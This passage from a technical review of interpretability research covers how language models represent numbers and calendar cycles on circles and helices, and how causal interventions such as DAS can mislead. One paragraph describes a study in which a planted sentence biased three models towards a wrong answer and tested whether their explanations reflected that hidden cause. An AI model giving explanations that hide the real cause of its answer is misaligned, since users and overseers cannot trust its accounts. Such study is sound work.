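Stronger evidence for the mechanism comes from the neurons in the feed-forward step of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose output weights lay largely in the DAS subspace for the answer, and found 28 for ordinary addition, about 0.2% of the layer's total. Using the same criterion, they found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

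The table gives the model's percentage accuracy with these neurons turned off, and with all the other neurons in the same step turned off. The calendar questions here have offsets of at most one cycle.

| Task | Normal | The 28 off | All others in the step off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |
| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |

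The neurons fall into groups by period. For example, the activations of neurons in the period-5 group repeat whenever the sum rises by 5, and these neurons write to the circle of period 5. Turning off only the two period-2 neurons moved probability from the correct month to neighbouring ones.

The neurons can also do the multiplication that the clock algorithm requires. Llama's feed-forward neurons are gated, so each one multiplies two quantities computed from the activation. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one quantity depends mainly on the starting value and the other mainly on the offset, at least for hours. In ordinary addition, both quantities depend on both numbers.

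The model's accuracy stayed well above chance when the 28 neurons were turned off, so other parts of the model must contribute. We still don't know how the model gets from 14 to February, because Feucht and colleagues left that step to later work.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies examined different circles at different places.

| | Circle that stores the input | Circles that hold the sum |
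|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Token | The starting day or month | The last token |
| Where interventions worked | Early layers, fading at about 15–17 | Layer 18 |
| Periods | 7 or 12 | 2, 5, 10 and longer |
| Main intervention | Write in a new day or month | Swap sums between tasks |

Most of the findings are compatible. A model has to represent the starting month as August before it can convert August to 8, so changing the input circle should change the answer whichever algorithm the model then uses.

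Engels and colleagues go too far in taking the input experiments as evidence that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sum is available several layers before the circle of answers, which is strong evidence against the suggestion that late layers compute the answer on that circle. Mistral might still work differently, and Feucht and colleagues caution against assuming that the mechanism they describe extends to other models.

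The separation between input and output sites holds more widely. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Shifting the starting month's activation towards the average for another month worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, while shifting the last token's activation towards the average for another answer worked mainly in the final third. The pattern was the same for weekdays and clock times. These results don't show which algorithm the models use between the two sites, because the same pattern is expected whether they add on a circle of months or in base 10.

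The input circle may not even represent a continuous angle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" on a given day moved Mistral's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next, which suggested that the circle represented time within the week. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2, the model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. These seven stable regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring, like spokes.

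Clock times shifted the activation along the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation along the ring, the model's predicted hour hardly changed. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the ring that is associated with time of day changed the prediction by one to two hours.

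The weekday ring therefore behaves more like seven separate labels than a continuous circle. This is consistent with Feucht and colleagues' proposal that the model looks up a number for each day. But it doesn't rule out rotation, because rotating by a whole number of days would never use the points in between.

### Trigonometry in ordinary addition

Circles with base-10 periods were already known from plain arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation at a number $a$ as a linear function of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and a sine and cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the resulting shape a generalized helix.

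To test the model's use of the helix, they wrote the fitted values into a run on a different number and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, at the best layer, the increases were:

| Replacement | Increase in logit |
|---|---|
| Recorded activation | 8.34 |
| Fitted helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the linear part | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

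A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the flexibility of the fit doesn't explain the result. But the helix isn't the whole representation, because the principal components did better than the helix for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x-a=0$.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads first bring the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. Feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn it into an answer.

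A helix for $a+b$ at the last token isn't enough to show that the model calculates with helices, for the same reason that Mistral's late circle of answers wasn't enough. The neurons provide better evidence. The important ones in layers 14 to 18 respond mainly to the helices for $a$ and $b$, while later ones respond mainly to the helix for $a+b$. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication that turns two helices into one.

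They also found that the helix for $a+b$ had a weaker causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B, possibly because of its gated neurons. Feucht and colleagues later found 28 gated neurons that partly fill this gap in the evidence.

### The same spectrum without the same structure

By themselves, the periods 2, 5 and 10 are poor evidence for any of these mechanisms. Fu and colleagues found peaks at these periods in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, and in older word embeddings. Even a list of how often each number occurs in a body of text has the same peaks, presumably because round numbers are common.

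They then trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same 10 billion tokens and tested whether linear probes could read a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. For the last digit ($T=10$), the transformer scored 0.85, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. An LSTM scored near 0, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Numbers with the same last digit were too widely scattered, as in the construction described earlier. Adding residual connections to the LSTM allowed it to learn separable groups.

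The training text also mattered. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in it with a number drawn at random according to overall frequency, which removed any link between a number and its context. A transformer trained on this text still had the peaks, but probes on it did no better than chance.

A model might not use remainders even if they can be read from its activations. When Fu and colleagues later trained both transformers on long addition problems, the one pretrained on normal text learned much faster. This suggests that something in its representations was useful, but not necessarily the remainders, because the random replacement had also removed everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text.

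Geometry can still narrow the search for a causal variable. According to Goodfire, the researchers would not have discovered Llama's addition mechanism without earlier work on Fourier features, which had identified the periods to look for. But the circle of months is just as easy to see, and it suggested the wrong algorithm for this model. The researchers decided between the two hypotheses about the algorithm with an intervention that would give a different result under each. When they swapped in activations from a month question, the model answered 14.

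## How can one show that a variable is nonlinear and has been recovered?

To show that a variable is nonlinear, one must show that linear maps fail, and that they don't fail because of a wrong site, a wrong algorithm or poor training. One must also show that the nonlinear map finds the variable in the network instead of computing it from other information. A high IIA alone establishes neither, and researchers have not settled on a standard procedure. The GRU experiments on onion codes came closest to one.

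### A protocol

The following steps put together controls that most experiments use only in part.

1. Plant the variable in a small network, once in a curved code and once in a flat one, and run the whole search on both. If the method misses the curved code, its failures on real networks mean little. If it reports a curve in the flat code, so do its successes.
2. On the real network, choose the site, the algorithm and the test inputs in advance. Train linear maps of every size, from one dimension to the whole activation, and give the nonlinear map the same training pairs and the same number of restarts. If a linear map passes all the later checks, the variable is linear at that site. If no map passes, nothing follows about the variable's shape.
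3. Repeat the nonlinear search on networks with random weights and on trained networks that fail the task. A similar score there means that the map can produce the answers without the network's help, as unrestricted maps did on random language models.
4. Leave some values of the variable out of training altogether, along with some of its combinations with other variables. New pairs of familiar values are too easy, because a map can learn what to write for each value.
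5. Test isolation with outputs that depend on other variables.
6. Compare the altered activations with natural ones. If they lie far apart, the network may be responding in a way it never does on real inputs.
7. Repeat everything with new random seeds, for the map and if possible for the network. If two runs give coordinates that differ by more than a relabelling, the difference comes from the training and not from the network's algorithm.

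Shuffled labels are a further control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on the cause of that answer. The cause was a planted sentence claiming that an expert had picked a particular wrong option, which made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. In the strongest case, the activations predicted the named option with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Editing them along the fitted direction had a larger effect than editing along a random direction of matched geometry, on all three seeds. But a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels reproduced 61–76% of that effect, so most of it did not depend on which option the sentence named.

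An experimenter can test a nonlinear map in the same way, by shuffling the values of $S$ among the inputs and retraining the map. Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring the size of each edit, because directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. If a control fails, the variable has not been established, but it might still act at another site or through another code.

### An angle and a radius in one plane

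The polar code makes a good planted test. The running sum $S$ from the digit task sets the angle, $\theta = 36^\circ \times S$, and a second variable sets the radius $r$ to 1 or 2. This gives 20 activations and 400 ordered pairs of base and source. The network outputs the $S$ that corresponds to the nearest of the ten angles, and it outputs the larger radius when the activation's length exceeds 1.5. A correct swap of $S$ changes the angle and leaves the radius the same.

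Swapping the whole plane gives the right $S$ in all 400 pairs but keeps the right radius in only 200. No other linear swap gets all 400 right, even though the network tolerates small errors. When the base and source are at opposite angles, a linear swap copies the same fraction of the difference along their common line, whichever has the larger radius. If the base has radius 2 and the source has radius 1, that fraction must be more than 114%, or the result is too short. If the base has radius 1 and the source has radius 2, it must be less than 83%, or the result is too long.

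The polar map gets all 400 pairs right. It also handles combinations absent from training. Even if no training input combines $S=3$ with $r=2$, the polar formula gives the correct activation, $(-0.62, 1.90)$, for a swap that produces this combination.

The table compares this case with two others that an experimenter might confuse with it. "Free map" stands for an unrestricted invertible network.

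| Check | Angle and radius share a plane | Each has its own subspace | The site carries neither variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the angle's plane: right $S$ | 100% | 100% | Near guessing |
| Same swap: radius unchanged | 50% | 100% | Not meaningful |
| Polar swap: both right | 100% | 100% | Near guessing |
| Free map, familiar values: both right | Up to 100% | Up to 100% | Up to 100% |
| Free map, values left out of training | May stay high | May stay high | Should fall |
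| Conclusion | Nonlinear | Linear | Not found |

An experimenter who tests only $S$ can't tell the first two cases apart and will call both linear. An experimenter who uses only a free map and familiar values can't tell any of the cases apart. The fall in the last column is likely but not certain, because free maps generalized to new random vectors on untrained equality networks.

### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

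The failures of the whole-plane swap have a pattern. It gets both outputs right whenever the two inputs have the same radius, and never otherwise. The bucketing method of Li and colleagues, which exposed the missing variable in their logic task, looks for such patterns in four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Draw a graph with one point per input, and link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted output. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link.
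4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

Finding the largest fully linked group takes too long in general, so the method grows groups from the ten best-connected inputs. In the planted example, 90 of the 190 pairs of different inputs are linked, and these links form two fully linked groups of ten inputs, one for each radius. The groups reveal the missing variable, which an average score of 50% would not.

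Li and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on prompts that describe ten people's actions ("John fills a cup with beer") and then ask about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the position of the relevant sentence in the list and looks up the answer there. When they swapped the whole activation at layer 15, only 24% of the pairs had a link. The dense group was mainly questions about the first three positions and the last. A classifier that used only the position picked out inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used SAE latents reached 98%. The hypothesis therefore works near the ends of the list but fails in the middle.

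A dense group can also be trivial. For the language attribute in *RAVEL*, a variant of DAS trained for isolation reached an IIA of only 14.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. The method found dense groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But when both cities in a pair are English-speaking, the swap passes even if it changes nothing. The groups therefore show that the subspace fails on swaps between languages, but not that it encodes the language within a group.

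### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Linear maps can also pass an interchange test for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a case they call an interpretability illusion. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

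Unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit $h_2$ could change the output but is dormant because it is zero on every input. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output.

Now suppose the swap is along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The base $x=1$ gives the activation $(1,0,1)$ and the source $x=5$ gives $(5,0,5)$. The swap adds $(2,2,0)$ to the base activation, giving $(3,2,1)$ and an output of $2\times2+1 = 5$. A successful swap of $x$ should produce this same output, yet $h_3$ has not changed. The two activations differ along $v$ only because of the disconnected unit, and the output changes only because the swap changes the dormant unit.

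The same thing can happen in a transformer's feed-forward layer, whose neurons affect the rest of the model only through an output matrix $W$. If $v$ combines a disconnected direction $v_0$ and a dormant direction $v_1$ in equal parts, the swap changes the layer's output by

$$\tfrac12\,\big(v_0\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,W v_1 .$$

Many directions are disconnected. In GPT-2 small, $W$ maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of each feed-forward layer have no effect.

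Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for the order of the names in the indirect object task, along one direction in layer 8's feed-forward neurons and one in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with the share of answers that changed in brackets. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

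| Swapped part | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| The whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The connected part of a residual stream direction is the part that the three attention heads known to copy the name can read. The direction found in the residual stream keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part. The feed-forward direction loses most of its effect, and swapping the whole layer does not help. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. They tested on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting to particular names is an unlikely explanation.

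Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, these directions reflect how networks distribute information. They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the connected part of the $h_3$ direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap along this vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

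That result depends on the vector's length. Rescaling the connected part to length 1 removes the loss, because the swap then gives $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of exactly 5. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does this rescaling, but they expect it to make the loss worse. The toy network still can't settle the dispute, because it has only one output. After rescaling, every direction that affects the output has the same connected part (apart from its sign), so the illusory direction passes too.

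Their objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. The feed-forward swap changed 4.2% of the answers in a model that is right 91.6% of the time, and they take this as a failure to find anything. The preference measure can also fall by half without changing any answers, for example when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three such effects together would change the answer.

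In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may learn only to return the source's answer. When Wu and colleagues ran the names task, a direction in the residual stream reached an IIA of 70%, while one in the feed-forward neurons reached 4%. The two groups therefore agree on where the variable can be found.

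Requiring a high IIA would have excluded the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 but not the illusory direction in the toy network. One can detect the illusory direction by comparing the altered activations with natural ones, because $h_2 = 0$ in every natural activation and the swap sets it to 2.

### Activations outside the normal range

Most interventions produce some activations that no input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric reason. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius $R$. Swapping one coordinate between $(R,0)$ and $(0,R)$ can give $(R,R)$, which is $\sqrt2\,R$ from the centre. They prove that unless the set of natural activations is a box with sides parallel to the axes, swapping coordinates between some pair of its points gives a point outside it.

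A good featurizer can therefore help by turning the natural set into a box. In polar coordinates, the 20 planted activations form a grid of two radii and ten angles, and every swap lands on another point of the grid. This works only if every radius occurs with every angle. If the radius were 2 only for even sums, even the correct polar swap could leave the natural set and so do worse on this check.

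Grant and colleagues tested three methods in language models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. All three produced activations that differed more from natural activations than natural activations differed from each other. One experiment they cite multiplied feature values by up to 15.

A departure is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but it can also switch on a pathway that natural inputs never use. In their example, three ReLU units read a four-dimensional activation, and the network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero. One of the units computes

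$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

which is zero for every natural activation. The activations for class A are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and one of those for class B is $(0,0,1,0)$. Adding the average difference between the classes turns this last one into $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The network then answers "A", but only because the normally silent unit has switched on. The experimenter gets the predicted answer and learns nothing about how the network recognizes class A.

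An activation that lies between natural ones can still cause the problem. The midpoint of the two class-A activations, $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, gives a total of zero, so the network does not classify it as A. Some departures from natural activations change the network's answer only in certain contexts, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the departures and testing each intervention in several contexts.

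Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. On artificial data with ten classes, DAS trained on this penalty alone reduced the distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. It also generalized better from one group of classes to another. Across runs, a larger distance in training predicted a lower IIA on the new classes ($R^2$ of 0.73). The penalty needs natural examples of each combination of values. They also caution that a small distance does not rule out hidden pathways.

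### Moving along a manifold

If a variable lies on a curve, an experimenter can stay in the normal range by moving along it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared this with moving in a straight line. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer. They then fitted a smooth curve $s(u)$ through the averages, where $u$ is the position along the curve. To go from one answer to another, they used the two paths

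$$\text{straight: } (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad\quad \text{curved: } s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big), \qquad 0\le t\le 1 .$$

The model's answer moved through the values in order along the curve, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it often jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any weekday.

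To score each path, they fitted a second curve, $\mathcal{M}_y$, to the model's normal output probabilities. The departure of a path is its average distance from this curve,

$$E = \int_0^1 \min_{q\in\mathcal{M}_y} \Big(-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\Big)\,dt ,$$

where $p(t)$ contains the model's output probabilities at step $t$. They also ran the test in reverse, by searching for activations that would make the outputs follow $\mathcal{M}_y$ and checking how closely these activations matched the curve $s$.

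| Task | Departure, curved path | Departure, straight path | Match with the curve, activations found from outputs ($R^2$) | Match with the curve, straight path ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the curved path reduced the departure by a factor of 2.8. The reverse search is better evidence than the forward one that the curve matters to the later layers, because it targeted outputs rather than points on the curve. However, it started from the same reduced activation space, and its match for ages was only moderate.

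These results concern the answer shortly before the model gives it, so the curves don't show how the model computes it, and neither does Mistral's late circle of weekdays. Wurgaft and colleagues list intermediate variables as future work, so they have not yet shown that a curve represents an intermediate step of a calculation.

Two related experiments come closer to a test of isolation. Wurgaft and colleagues gave a language model random walks on a $5\times5$ grid of arbitrary words and fitted a curved sheet to its activations. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model estimates the distribution from which a list of numbers was drawn. Moving its activations in a straight line to change the mean also shifted the spread of its predictions away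 from the correct value. Moving them along a fitted curve kept the spread much closer to that value.

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting a manifold to natural activations could rule out the degenerate maps that an unrestricted search allows. This would certainly limit which activations a map can write. They used the known order of the values to fit their curves, while *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes the need for those labels by learning the manifold from activations. But neither approach determines which coordinates the network uses on a surface such as the polar disc.

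### Why a recovered variable may not be unique

More than one candidate variable can pass every check. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms aligned causally with the same network, and that a single algorithm aligned with different subspaces of it. A successful interchange test therefore doesn't rule out other algorithms unless the experimenter tests them too, ideally on swaps for which the algorithms predict different outputs.

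Learning the variables from activations alone has a more basic problem, known from independent component analysis (ICA). ICA tries to recover independent sources from their mixture. If the mixing can be any nonlinear function and all the data come from one distribution, the sources are not identifiable, meaning that different sets of sources fit the data equally well.

Three different pairs of independent variables describe the round, bell-shaped cloud in the polar plane exactly. The first is its horizontal and vertical coordinates, the second is $r$ and $\theta$, and the third is $r$ and $\theta + g(r)$, where $g$ rotates each ring by an amount that depends on its radius. No amount of further data from the cloud can distinguish between these pairs.

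Causal variables can be identified using data from changed conditions. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) prove this for interventions on the variables that generate the data in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*. A perfect intervention gives a variable a new distribution that does not depend on its usual causes. With two variables, the original data and data from one perfect intervention on each are enough to recover them, barring finely tuned coincidences. With more than two variables, two different perfect interventions on each are enough. The theorems assume that the number of variables is known, and they recover the variables only up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one.

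In the plane, the experimenter could first collect inputs with only large radii. The horizontal and vertical coordinates then depend on each other, which rules them out as independent sources. The experimenter could next collect inputs whose angles cluster near $0^\circ$. For these inputs, $\theta + g(r)$ depends on $r$, which rules out the twisted pair. This procedure identifies the variables that generate the data, but the experimenter still needs an interchange test to show that the network uses them.

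*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals to match claims to evidence. A probe provides evidence only of association. Successful swaps provide evidence at the level of intervention, because they show that changing this part of the activation has the predicted effect on the tested inputs. Neither justifies calling the result *the* variable that the network uses, because the evidence identifies only an equivalence class, the set of explanations that the tests can't tell apart.

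They put claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt on the highest rung and consider them largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic about the effect of the edit itself, since anyone can change an activation and rerun the same prompt. The difficulty is showing that the edit changed only the named concept.

The equivalence class also depends on the inputs. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. It can provably recover sentiment if sentiment changes separately in the pairs, but not if sentiment and topic always change together. Similarly, if the radius and the angle in the plane always change together in the data, an experimenter can't tell whether the network treats them as two variables or one.
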